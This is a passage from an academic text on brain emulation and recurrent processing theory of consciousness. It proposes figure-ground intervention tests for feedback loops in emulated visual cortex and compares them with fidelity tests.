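Mitelut (2024), in *A theory of neural emulators*, would not count any of this against a fitted model. Mitelut argues that a model trained only to predict neural activity and behaviour could eventually have the conscious states of the animal it copies, because those states depend on the activity, not on its cause. He applies this to local recurrent processing too. The main evidence is that electrical stimulation during brain surgery can make people see images or feel emotions. But the current acts on a brain whose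 loops are still working, so this shows that an artificial cause can start an experience, not that the experience could continue without the loops.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

The emulator can check for a loop directly. She records the feedback V1 receives on one trial, then repeats the trial with the recording in place of live feedback. The late rates stay at 20 and 14, although the higher areas no longer influence V1. Next she silences a few V1 neurons for 10 ms, once with live feedback and once with the recording. The signals returning to V1 change after one round trip only when the feedback is live. The mouse V1 model that received recorded feedback from LM could reproduce late activity but would fail this check.

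An unrolled copy of the emulation passes every part of the test if the emulator applies each intervention to all the copies of the relevant neurons. The test therefore cannot distinguish a looping program from an unrolled one. It also provides no evidence about the wiring reading, because the same program produces the same firing rates on any hardware.

The functional and dynamical readings disagree about an emulation that still finds the square after the experimenter cuts the feedback. On the functional reading, it may see as before. On the dynamical reading, it has lost the loops between areas and would need loops within V1 or between V1 and V2 to make up for them. The test can't settle which reading is right. Likewise, the NMDA step shows whether the modelled current contributes to the modulation, but not whether experience needs the receptor itself.

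A failure is also hard to interpret. If the modeller set the strength of feedback too low, the modulation could shrink from 6 spikes per second to 1 even with every loop intact. Merging all the inhibitory neurons into one population could also weaken it. When experiments on monkeys found no extra firing inside the figure, no one concluded that the monkeys could not see it.

### Comparison with tests of fidelity

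Linssen and Koene propose testing the emulated person's skills and the emulated network. The network tests compare firing rates, intervals between spikes, correlations, synchrony and responses to stimuli with measurements from brains. In both kinds of test the emulation should match the original, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too.

The textured square would fit easily into the network tests, and a masked square into the tests of the person. A fidelity test measures how closely the emulation's responses match the original's, and a fitted model could score well on that without containing any feedback. In the figure-ground test, the laboratory would also interfere with the causes of the responses and check whether the responses change in the right way. Linssen and Koene want emulations to copy the brain's mechanisms, so such interventions would suit their purpose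 as well as RPT's. They suggest comparing an emulation with deliberately altered versions of itself, though mainly to check choices such as the length of the time step. They consider a comprehensive set of tests necessary for judging fidelity, but not sufficient.

Matching an emulation to a particular person is harder than matching one to monkeys, because researchers can rarely record spikes from a healthy person's V1. They could instead record her EEG while measuring how well she detects textured squares at different mask delays. They would have to do this before the scan, because scanning involves cutting the brain into slices.
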